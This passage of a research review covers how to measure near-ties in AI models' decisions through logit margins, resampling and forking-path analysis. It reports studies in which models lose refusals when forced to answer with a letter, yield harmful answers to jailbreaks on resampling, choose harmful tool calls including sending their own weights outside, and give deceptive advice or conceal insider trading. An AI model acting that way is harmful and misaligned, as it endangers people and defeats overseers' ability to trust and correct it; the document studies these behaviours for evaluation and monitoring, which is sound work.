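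If a model chooses by letter rather than content, swapping the options changes which one it picks, but resampling would rarely do so. The sensible response is to fix the prompt rather than ask a person to judge the dilemma.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether the letter or the position causes the bias. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) separated the two by shuffling letters and positions independently. Models usually favoured the letter A more strongly than the first position. The preference for A persisted in models of every size, while the effect of position shrank more as models grew. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) found that the placement of a model's two highest-rated options could strengthen or weaken the bias. *GYROval* (2026) says the direction of the bias is still contested,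 and concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns only text. It also reports that step-by-step reasoning does not eliminate the bias, which fits the partial improvement that Won and colleagues saw.

The average effect of option order in recent models can be small. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), putting an option first raised its share by 2.1 percentage points, and 83% of model-question pairs gave the same answer in all 33 draws. There were some large exceptions, mostly from GPT-5 mini. In one set of tests, the model favored the first option by 15.8 points when it had to restate its view in its own words, but favored the last by 12.9 points when it had to pick from a list. A correction measured with one question format could therefore make the bias worse in another.

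### Probability outside the pair

The fifth step catches prompts that the model was not going to answer with a letter. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked how often the most likely first token was a valid option letter. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, this happened only 9.5% of the time. On the other questions, the model would have opened with something else, such as "I believe the answer is".

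The letters' scores were still informative. When Cappelletti and colleagues ignored all other tokens and took the highest-scoring letter, Llama was right on 63.1% of the questions. So a margin between two unlikely letters carries some information. It describes which letter the model would choose if forced to give one, even though the model was about to output something else.

A valid letter can also be misleading, because "A" might be the start of "A possible answer could be C". Cappelletti and colleagues reduced both problems by beginning the model's reply with a fixed phrase that ends in "my answer is:". This raised Llama's share of valid first tokens on MMLU from 9.5% to 99.3%. The method works less well on some models. For Phi-4-14B, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

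For questions about safety, telling a model to answer with only a letter may change its decision. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested this with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, chemistry and hacking that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused to answer in open-ended form. When the prompt listed the options but didn't specify an answer format, the token that opens refusals had a probability of about 0.5. Telling the model to reply with only a letter cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three versions of the instruction had the same effect.

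The researchers also switched off some of the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Switching off the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters raised the refusal token's probability from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads changed little. This suggests that picking a letter competes with refusing, although the effect is modest and did not appear in the second model they tested, Qwen3-8B.

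Those questions did not include refusal as an option, so a model following the instruction had no way to decline. Jaipersaud and Creager's prompts list refusal as one of the two options, which avoids the most direct form of the problem. But their model still has to choose between a described refusal and a described harm, which may not involve the same internal process as refusing a user.

### First tokens and the text that follows

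Even when the logit margin clearly favors one option letter, the model may choose a different option when it can answer freely. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the model's full written answer, which a trained classifier identified. On survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 13.3% for the 70B version.

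In many of the disagreements, the first-token method picked an opinion but the written answer was a refusal. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" category, which the first-token scores did not show. An example answer in the prompt could also distort the scores. When the 70B model's prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", its first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that the written answers also generally scored higher on MMLU.

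These models are old, and the larger ones did better, so mismatch rates of 66% are probably rare today when the prompt asks plainly for a letter. Newer models pose a different problem in ordinary replies, because the first token often decides only the style. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forced a model to begin its solutions to school maths problems with openers of different ranks. The top-ranked opener had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth had 0.000013, a margin of nearly 11. Yet the solutions were correct 87.7% of the time with the first and 85.4% with the twentieth.

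A large logit gap between two opening words therefore may not mean a large gap between outcomes. The opening word is much more informative for refusals than for maths, because "I" and "Sure" usually lead to different outcomes. Researchers can check how informative it is for a given model by letting the model finish a sample of its replies.

### What moves the margin

Jaipersaud and Creager go further than most researchers by testing the same decisions as single-letter choices, written answers and actions. Their 14 goals range from finishing a weekly report on time to preventing a hundred deaths. Two of the goals, serving American interests and protecting the model's own harmlessness from retraining, come from earlier safety tests. Their 18 harms range from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every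 harm gives 252 conflicts, each with its own average margin.

The researchers wanted to know whether two simple quantities, the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, could predict these margins. To avoid imposing their own views, they had the model compare the goals two at a time and pick the one that would be worse to lose. They did the same for the harms. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the comparisons into one score per item, chosen so that

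P(losing goal *i* is worse than losing goal *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*)))

where *u* is a goal's importance score. A single scale described the comparisons very well, agreeing with the model's choice on 99% of the goal pairs and 98% of the harm pairs. None of these comparisons set a goal against a harm.

The scores then went into an additive model of the margin:

Margin ≈ α + β₁ × (importance of the goal) − β₂ × (severity of the harm)

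In an additive model, a more important goal shifts the margin towards harm by the same amount whatever the harm is. Jaipersaud and Creager fitted the model's three constants on some of the conflicts and predicted the margins for the rest. The predictions explained 55.8% of the variation in those margins (R²). Importance alone explained 23.4% and severity alone 30.2%. The additive model did almost as well when they held out every conflict involving a particular goal (54.4%) or a particular harm (55.7%). Adding a term that let importance and severity interact raised the original 55.8% only to 59.2%.

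This is a good result for three constants and scores from separate questions. It also suggests that near-ties should lie roughly where the pull of the goal equals the push of the harm. It takes a less important goal to balance a mild harm than a severe one.

But the additive model isn't precise enough to identify near-ties. Its R² is .558, so its typical error is about two thirds of the error from guessing the average margin for every conflict. Giving each goal and each harm its own freely fitted effect raised the R² to .810, so much of the variation the scores don't explain is specific to individual goals and harms. An overseer could use the additive model to choose which conflicts to examine, but would then have to measure their margins directly.

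### From a letter to a tool call

A margin between letters matters to an overseer only if it is related to what the model does. Jaipersaud and Creager tested this in two stages. The model first answered A or B as before. They then instructed it to act by calling one of two tools in a fictional sandbox, one that carried out the harm and one that declined.

For each prompt, they also made two copies of the conversation, identical except that one contained the harmful letter and the other the refusal letter. They then let the model continue from each copy. This showed how the model acts after each choice, even one it would almost never make by itself.

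The inserted letter nearly settled the matter. A harmful tool call followed 98.1% of inserted harmful choices and 3.4% of inserted refusals. (These are fitted rates for an average prompt. The raw counts were 2,483 and 71 out of 2,520 each.) If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the two rates, the overall chance of a harmful action is

P(harmful action) = *q*₀ + (*q*₁ − *q*₀) / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

The margin *d* and the temperature *T* determine how often the model picks each letter, and the two rates determine what happens afterwards. At the temperature of 0.7 used in the test, the formula gives:

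| Logit margin | P(harmful letter) | Predicted P(harmful action) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.946 | 0.930 |

The probability of the letter and the probability of the action are almost the same near a tie but differ far from one. At a margin of −5, nearly all the predicted harm comes from runs in which the model chose to refuse and then did the harmful thing, so widening the margin further would hardly reduce that harm. The 3.4% failure rate is an average, and the failures may cluster in a few conflicts, but letting the rates differ between conflicts improved the predictions only slightly.

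The setup made agreement between letter and action likely, because the tool call came straight after the letter in the same conversation and the two tools matched the two options. The prompt told the model it could reconsider. Still, the result shows only that this model acts in line with a choice already in its context, and doesn't establish that letter margins predict behaviour in general.

The test also suggests how common close decisions were. When the model chose its own letters, 62 of the 252 conflicts had harmful-action rates near 0, 135 had rates near 1, and the other 55 (22%) fell in between. These 55 may not all be near-ties, because each rate pools ten prompts. If the model always refused in one option order and never refused in the other, the rate would also be about 0.5.

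### A tie in one prompt is not a tie in another

So far the prompts had described each conflict in a few lines. Jaipersaud and Creager then rewrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios with names, deadlines and a reason why the harmful action would save the goal. The question at the end still offered the same two options. They plotted the new margins against the old ones and fitted a line:

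Contextual margin = −7.53 + 1.10 × compact margin

The slope is close to 1, so the scenarios mostly moved all the margins towards refusal by a similar amount. The margins also kept much of their original order, with a rank correlation of .69, where 1 means an identical order.

The shift is so large that near-ties occur on different conflicts under the two prompts. A conflict that is tied in the scenario, with a contextual margin of zero, typically has a compact margin of 7.53/1.10, or about 6.8, which is a probability of harm above 0.998 on the short prompt. Conversely, a tie on the short prompt corresponds to a contextual margin of −7.53, or a harm probability of about 0.0005 in the scenario.

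Screening conflicts with short prompts and keeping only those with a margin near zero would therefore miss most of the close calls in the longer setting. Short prompts are more useful for ranking conflicts by risk, though at a correlation of .69 the ranking still gets many individual conflicts wrong.

The form of the answer also mattered. Jaipersaud and Creager kept the scenarios but asked the model either to describe its next step in a sentence or to make a tool call. Another language model sorted the responses into harmful actions, refusals and responses that were neither, such as passing the decision to someone else. They also built a simulated mailbox in which the model made a series of tool calls, and varied how explicit the conflict was.

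| Setting | Reached harm or refusal | Harmful share of those | Overall harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, forced choice | 1 (by design) | .375 | .375 |
| Scenario, free text | .917 | .521 | .478 |
| Scenario, tool call | .869 | .849 | .738 |
| Mailbox, harmful action named in the prompt | .768 | .590 | .453 |
| Mailbox, messages open but action not named | .585 | .434 | .254 |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | .158 | .176 | .028 |

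The last column is the product of the two before it. In the scenarios, the harmful rate was nearly twice as high with the tool call as with the forced choice. The wording may explain some of this. In the forced choice, the harmful option is described as a transfer to "an unauthorized outside party", whereas in the other formats the model has to infer from the scenario that the recipient has no authorisation. The tool prompt also contained extra technical instructions, including a line about how harmful attempts would count, so more than the answer format changed.

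In the conflict over the model weights, the model's choice depended heavily on the prompt format. The harmful option had an average probability of 0.84 on the short prompt, but below 0.001 in all ten forced-choice versions of the scenario, suggesting a very secure refusal. Yet when the model answered the same scenario in a sentence or with a tool call, it chose to send the weights all ten times in each format. A small correction to the forced-choice margin would not have predicted this.

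In the mailbox, the harmful rate fell to .028 when the model had to find and open the relevant messages itself. Only about 13% of runs were refusals, while 84% reached no resolution. In one of the unresolved runs, the model listed the inbox, opened a single message about an unrelated contact and declared that nothing needed doing. The low rate therefore doesn't mean that the margins were wide, since in most runs the model never reached a decision. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because one of the researchers agreed with the judging model on only 25 of 30 runs in a check across the three mailbox settings.

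These numbers all come from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is well behind the current frontier. The shifts could differ in size and even direction in other models. The method can be used with any model that exposes its token probabilities, but the offset of −7.53 applies only to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Evidence from other models suggests that forced choices can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough for a fitted ranking to predict new ones with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being promised that the best entry would bring about an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked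 outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect differences in effort. Working harder for a reward differs from deciding whether to cause harm, but the result is another reason not to assume that a clear margin in a forced choice predicts how a model will act.

It is safest to measure the margin in the same prompt and format the model will use when it decides. For an agent that uses tools, this means finding the token where the tool calls for the two options first differ, which may not be in the tool's name. In the scenario about the weights, the agent would use the same "send message" tool to leak them or to send a harmless public document to the internal security desk. The two calls differ only in the codes for the recipient and the attachment, so an overseer who compared only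 the tool names would miss a near-tie between them.

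## Resampling to see how often the outcome changes

When token probabilities are unavailable, or the first token reveals little about how a long answer will end, evaluators can send the same prompt many times and count the outcomes. This is slower and less precise than reading a logit margin, but it uses whole responses, so evaluators don't have to guess which token indicates a refusal.

The procedure has four steps:

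1. Fix the prompt, temperature and other settings, and generate *n* responses.
2. Label each response, for example as a refusal or as compliance. The labeller, or judge, is usually another language model.
3. Divide the count of the less common label by *n*. The result is the minority share, and the closer it is to 0.5, the closer the decision.
4. Calculate a range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced this share.

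The last step matters because small samples are noisy. If a model complies in 4 of 10 responses, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true compliance rate runs from 17% to 69%. If it complies in 40 of 100, the interval narrows to between 31% and 50%.

The minority share also makes decisions look less close than they are. Five samples can't split evenly, and whichever outcome appears less often counts as the minority, so a decision with exactly even odds has an average minority share of only 0.31. Choosing the outcome of interest in advance, such as a harmful response, and recording its share avoids this bias.

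### How many samples it takes

If the less common outcome has probability *q*, the chance that *n* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability therefore takes

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *q*)

| Rate of the less common outcome | Chance that five samples all agree | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
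| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

Five identical answers are therefore weak evidence that a decision was secure. If the minority outcome occurs 10% of the time, five samples will all agree 59% of the time. If an outcome never appears in *n* samples, its rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so thirty refusals in a row are compatible with a compliance rate of nearly 10%.

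Finding very close calls is much cheaper than ruling out rare ones. An overseer could keep sampling until a second outcome appears or the budget runs out, and on an exact tie this takes three samples on average. (Stopping early distorts the estimated share, so the overseer would need fresh samples to measure it.)

The samples also have to be independent, which rules out repeats under greedy decoding.

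### Harmful answers behind a safe greedy reply

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's safety training) that got a safe answer under greedy decoding. When they sampled 16 answers, 3 were harmful. If the true rate is 3/16, the chance of at least one harmful answer in another 16 is 1 − (13/16)^16, or 96%. The rate is uncertain, with an interval of about 7% to 43%, but even at 7% the chance would be about two thirds.

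They picked this prompt as an illustration, and the paper describes some of its figures for whole models as simulated, so the paper isn't good evidence of how common such cases are. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this directly by sending 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models and drawing 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one to 74.0% of them over 10,000 samples. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

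Most of these cases probably aren't near-ties. An answer that turns up once in 10,000 samples has log-odds of about −9, so the refusal is very secure by ordinary standards, though even that rate matters for a model with millions of users. Mistakes by the judge can also inflate the "at least one" count. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer for about 63% of requests even if the model never produced one.

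Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. They added a vector to the model's residual stream that weakens refusals, sampled from this altered model, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

Estimated harmful rate = (1/*k*) Σ [*p*(answer) / *q*(answer)] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

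Here *k* is the number of samples, *p* is the probability of the answer under the original model and *q* is its probability under the altered one. For example, if every harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model, each harmful sample counts as 0.001. If 100 of 1,000 samples are harmful, the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001. The method's estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it needs the model's weights, so someone who can see only text can't use it.

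Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated harmful rate was 0.0002 on the original wording and 0.45 on the worst of 25 rewordings, a shift of more than 8 in log-odds. A typical rewording would have a smaller effect, but a decision that looks settled after thousands of samples from one wording can be a near-tie in another. An overseer who can draw 100 samples may learn more from ten samples of each of ten wordings than from 100 samples of one.

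### How often refusals flip

In a study revised in October 2026, Larsen measured how common unstable refusals are. The study used 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws), for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

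Larsen counted a prompt as a flip if its 20 labels were not all the same. Gemma flipped on 18% of prompts, and each of the other models flipped on 26% to 28%.

This definition is much looser than a near-tie, since one differing label out of 20 is enough. The flip rate also rises with the number of samples per prompt. A prompt with a 2% minority outcome has a 10% chance of flipping within 5 samples and a 33% chance within 20, so flip rates from studies that used different numbers of samples aren't comparable. A stricter measure in the same study found that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed on 7% to 12% of prompts.

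Many of the flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate across the models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, and the share of prompts on which fewer than 16 labels agreed fell from 10.2% to 4.8%. So for about one harmful prompt in twenty, these models were fairly close to a tie between complying in full and refusing at least in part.

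A persistent user could exploit this. Of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs, 454 produced full compliance at least once. For those pairs, the median expected number of attempts needed was two.

Larsen also calculated how many samples a safety test needs, though not to find near-ties. For Llama, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority label of three responses matched it on 95.1%. Three samples are therefore reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but on a prompt where the model complies 10% of the time, they would miss the compliance 73% of the time.

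### Flips that come from the judge

Between 5% and 12% of prompts flipped even at temperature 0, where every run should have given the same answer. Rounding error caused some of these flips, and it also made Khan and Kumar R's greedy answers differ. Llama's five greedy responses matched character for character on 73.4% of prompts, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5.

When a model's responses to a prompt are identical, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and on 9 of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5. Those 9 prompts are among the 81 that flipped for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, so the judge caused at least a ninth of those flips.

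The true share could be much higher. If the judge had been equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would have given mixed labels to about 51, well over half of the 81. Nobody knows whether it was as inconsistent on the other prompts, because responses that come out identical five times may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. Larsen could not run the check for the other two models. For Llama, the judge's inconsistency on identical text explains almost none of the flips.

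The judge ran at temperature 1, so its label for a borderline response could change between runs even if the model was not close to changing its answer. Running the judge greedily would remove most of this noise, but it would not make the labels on borderline responses more accurate. A better precaution is to judge some responses twice and compare the judge's disagreement rate with the flip rate. Larsen compared Haiku with a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, on two of the models, and the judges agreed on 89.1% of responses. Keeping only those responses lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%, so much of the instability remains when both judges agree on the labels.

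### Which prompts flip

Instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found 112 in this group. On 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of 20 labels agreed, compared with 22% of the 118 prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. One request for copyrighted content received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones.

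Larsen suggests that the models were unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Some of the instability may also come from the labels, because a model asked for a long passage might produce a summary, a few lines or an inaccurate version, and it isn't clear which of these count as compliance. An overseer who sent every unstable prompt for review would spend much of the time on song lyrics and book extracts. A clearer rule about copyright might settle more of these cases than reviewing them individually.

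Simple features of the wording also predicted which prompts would be unstable. A classifier using only eight of them, including the number of words, their average length and the number of obviously sensitive terms, reached an AUROC of 0.73. Prompts with words like "bomb" tended to be more stable, and prompts with several sentences less so. A near-tie detector based on a model's internal states should beat this kind of baseline, since otherwise it may only be detecting how the prompt is written.

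### Predicting the result of resampling

If resampling is too slow to run on every request, another model could learn to predict its result. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses the first few tokens of an answer to estimate how likely the finished answer is to be unsafe.

To create ProbGuard's training data, the researchers let three open models write the first 5 to 15 tokens of an answer, sampled 16 continuations from that point, and had a judge label each one safe or unsafe. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the target was 0.25. For each token so far, ProbGuard receives the 50 most likely candidates, averaged into one vector weighted by their probabilities. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.55 and "Sorry" has 0.45, the vector reflects both words, whereas a monitor that reads only the text would receive just "Sure".

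Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and sampled shares. For Qwen3-8B's answers to one set of held-out prompts, ProbGuard scored 0.0141, and the best of 13 existing methods scored 0.1151. The square roots of these scores give typical errors of about 12 percentage points for ProbGuard and 34 for the other method. Some of the 12 points must be noise in the targets, because shares based on 16 samples typically differed by 7 points from shares based on 128.

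Most of the improvement over existing methods seems to come from training on sampled shares, which many of the rivals were never designed to predict. The probabilities of tokens that the model didn't choose seem to add a smaller amount. A version that received only the chosen tokens scored 0.0159, almost as well as the version that also received those probabilities. The gap was proportionally larger for the other two models, at 0.0286 against 0.0227 and 0.0055 against 0.0043.

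The judge limits what ProbGuard can learn about low risks. In a test on labelled responses, it wrongly labelled 5.8% of the safe ones unsafe, or about one in 17. If it did the same here, an answer with no risk could easily get a target of 1 in 16. This matters less around 0.5, where near-ties are. As a filter that could stop Qwen3-8B after ten tokens, ProbGuard cut the success rates of six jailbreak methods from between 24% and 62% to at most 1% each. However, it needs the top 50 token probabilities, which outside users of a hosted model rarely get.

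### Honest and deceptive advice

Resampling would be more useful if bad decisions were less stable than good ones. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) reports that deceptive advice is less stable than honest advice.

They wrote a set of dilemmas called DoubleBind in which honesty has an adjustable price. In one, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate did. The user can either accept the praise, which is deceptive, or credit the teammate and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. They also added prices to DailyDilemmas, an existing collection. In the main tests, six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families had to recommend option A or B, either immediately or after writing out some reasoning.

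When the models answered immediately, they gave the honest option a higher probability about 80% of the time. Reasoning generally made them more honest, and longer reasoning tended to have a larger effect. In the human studies that Yuan and colleagues cite, time to deliberate made people less honest.

Yuan and colleagues then disturbed the decisions in three ways and recorded how often the recommendation changed:

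- **Paraphrase.** They changed the wording and punctuation of each dilemma, and also varied which option came first.
- **Resampling.** They generated five pieces of reasoning per dilemma at temperature 1 and compared the first recommendation with the other four.
- **Activation noise.** They added a small random vector to one layer's output at every step of the reasoning, scaled to 2% of the size of the last token's vector.

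In each test, deceptive recommendations became honest much more often than honest ones became deceptive, though the paper shows these rates only in charts, without exact numbers. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deception is metastable, a physics term for a state that lasts until a disturbance moves it into a more stable one. In their account, honest answers occupy a larger region of the model's internal space than deceptive ones, and writing out reasoning moves the model through that space until it settles in the larger region.

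They also tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could predict Gemma 3 27B's recommendation by reading its reasoning, cut off just before the decision. Gemini predicted correctly about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest but only about 53% when it was deceptive.

### Base rates explain much of the difference

The resampling result doesn't need a special explanation. Suppose that on some dilemma a model recommends honesty with probability *p*. The chance that the first sample is honest and the second deceptive is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the reverse is (1 − *p*)*p*, which is the same. Changes in the two directions are therefore equally common on average, however much *p* varies between dilemmas. The flip rates differ only because they divide equal numbers of changes by groups of different sizes:

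Flip rate of deceptive answers / flip rate of honest answers = share of honest answers / share of deceptive answers

Imagine 1,000 dilemmas, with honest first answers to 800 and deceptive first answers to 200. If 80 honest answers change on the next sample, about 80 deceptive ones will too, so the flip rates are 10% for honest answers and 40% for deceptive ones. A model that recommended tea over coffee 80% of the time would show the same pattern, so the higher flip rate does not by itself show that deceptive answers are metastable.

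The geometric account could still be true, but the resampling result adds no evidence for it beyond the fact that the models usually recommend honesty. Much the same applies to the paraphrase result if the baseline was one wording among several. A further problem is that the paraphrases also varied the order of the options, and Yuan and colleagues report that the models favoured whichever option came last. If many deceptive recommendations appeared because the deceptive option was last, moving it to first place would reverse them regardless of the shape of the model's internal space.

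Activation noise is a better test in principle, because answers can be compared with and without it. But a small disturbance early in the reasoning can change a word that was nearly tied with an alternative, and the model then writes a different argument. In that case, adding noise would be little more than another way of resampling. When the models answered immediately and noise was added only once, it had a significant effect only for Gemma 3 12B on DailyDilemmas. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise has to build up over many steps to push the model out of a deceptive state. Comparing flips under noise with flips from ordinary resampling would help show which explanation is right.

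Researchers could run a fairer experiment with DoubleBind's adjustable prices by raising the price of honesty until a model recommended each option half the time, then repeating the three tests. If base rates alone explained the difference in flip rates, the rates would now be equal, so any remaining difference would support the metastable reading.

### The remaining evidence for metastability

Some of the paper's other results are harder to explain by base rates. Yuan and colleagues made the models give a provisional answer after each sentence of reasoning. They looked at cases in which reasoning had changed the immediate answer, with equal numbers changing from honest to deceptive and from deceptive to honest. Runs of honest provisional answers lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones. Balancing the cases removes the simplest form of the base-rate problem, although a general tendency towards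 honesty could still shorten the deceptive runs.

They also took the internal states at the end of two pieces of reasoning that led to the same recommendation, and moved in small steps from one state to the other. If deceptive answers occupy scattered pockets, the path between two of them should sometimes pass through states that don't produce the deceptive answer. For Gemma 3 12B, the recommendation's probability stayed above 0.5 along all 192 honest paths but only 161 of 192 deceptive ones. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 294 of 294 and 146 of 294. For the smallest Gemma and Qwen models, the probability stayed above 0.5 along every path of both kinds unless the experimenters added noise. Such pockets seem to exist in some models, but they can't be the general reason for the flip rates.

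Another possibility is that deceptive recommendations are less stable because they come from dilemmas where the options are more evenly matched. In one example, a babysitter can tell strict vegetarian parents that their child ate a chicken sandwich, or lie and say the babysitter ate it. The two options might reasonably be close for a model, since the lie protects the child. Yuan and colleagues reply that different models became more honest on different dilemmas, with an average overlap of only 0.17 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. This is evidence against the same dilemmas being close for every model, but each model could still have its own close dilemmas, which is roughly what the near-tie explanation would predict.

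The prediction test is also less striking than it first appears, because the reasoning did contain clues to deception. Gemini identified 53% of the deceptive cases, which Yuan and colleagues call chance level, but it wrongly labeled only about 3% of the honest cases deceptive, compared with about half for random guessing. On a balanced sample, this means its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. It missed about half of the deceptive cases because it usually predicted honesty. The gap in accuracy between deceptive and honest cases narrowed in a follow-up that used the first 1,000 words of reasoning from three models. Accuracy was 70% to 81% on deceptive cases and 93% to 99% on honest ones, though some of those extracts probably revealed the decision.

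### Inconsistent answers and deceptive aims

Even a large and well-controlled difference in flip rates wouldn't show that a model was trying to deceive anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The program makes the trade and conceals it a quarter of the time. Its answers change from run to run, but nothing in the program selects the false report because it would mislead someone.

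Sampling can have a similar effect in a language model. Shkolnikov gave two open models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. In most cases, the sampling settings removed the false answer before the draw. In the remaining cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, sometimes even though the true answer had the higher score. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for treating such an answer as the model's preference.

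By this argument, a deceptive recommendation that disappears on resampling is relatively weak evidence of a deceptive aim, since the model usually recommends something else. A model with a settled tendency to mislead would do so repeatedly, and its low flip rate would make its answers look secure. Yuan and colleagues warn against reading intent into their results. People assigned the "honest" and "deceptive" labels, and the models only gave advice.

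Changing whether a falsehood could deceive the listener would give better evidence. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, a simulated trader had received inside information and its manager asked about it. One model's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know, and the other model's was 13 points higher. The effect was much weaker for negatively phrased questions, at 8 points and 1 point. The experiment doesn't show where the tendency to conceal came from, but it does link the false answer to what the listener would believe, which repeating an unchanged prompt can't do.

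## Finding when the choice is settled, in the text and in the layers

Resampling whole answers shows how often the outcome changes, but not when it is settled. The timing matters to an overseer because a monitor has to act almost at once if the opening sentence fixes the outcome. A margin measured at the end of the reasoning would then look wide even if the choice began as a near-tie.

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so unlike the drift-diffusion model, it has no boundary that ends a decision within a token. Researchers have therefore used both generated tokens and layers as stand-ins for time.

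When a model writes out its reasoning, each randomly drawn token becomes part of the input for the next, so the same prompt can lead to different chains of reasoning. Between the first layer and the last, however, nothing is random apart from rounding error. If the scores favour one answer at layer 15 and another at layer 30, they will do so every time the model runs that prompt. A near-tie partway through the layers therefore shows, at most, that a small change to the input or the internal state might have changed the result, not that another run could have gone the other way.

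### Forking paths in generated text

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to find forking points, the places in a text where the distribution of final outcomes changes sharply. It has five steps:

1. Generate one answer greedily (the base path) and record the likely alternatives at each position.
2. Return to each position. For every token that had a probability of at least 5% there, insert that token and sample 30 continuations.
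3. Use another language model to extract the final answer from each continuation.
4. Average the results over the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Look for positions where this average changes abruptly.

If *o*(*t*, *w*) is the distribution of outcomes after token *w* at position *t*, the fourth step is

*o*(*t*) = Σ *p*(*w*) × *o*(*t*, *w*)

Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" with probability 0.7 and with "Sure" with probability 0.3. Suppose also that it refuses in 27 of 30 continuations after "I" and in 3 of 30 after "Sure". Before the first word, the probability of refusal is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. Once the model has written "I", the probability rises to 0.9.

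To detect abrupt changes, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far each distribution was from the first one and tested whether that distance ever jumped. This test can miss changes when the model starts near a tie. If the probability of refusal starts at 0.5, then 0.9 and 0.1 are equally far from the start, so the test could miss a reversal from one to the other. With only two outcomes, tracking the probability of one of them directly is safer.

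They analysed GPT-3.5's answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of answers with at least one change point ranged from zero for a coin-flipping puzzle to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. In one answer about an actress, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin" and the outcome distribution collapsed to Mia Sara. In a physics answer, the fork came at a digit, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, so a fairly close choice between tokens was also a close choice between outcomes. Other forks were at less obvious places, such as an opening bracket.

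The actress example shows why the end of the text is a poor place to measure closeness. The final answer had a probability of about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. By then, the margin mostly reflects how strongly the earlier text implies the answer.

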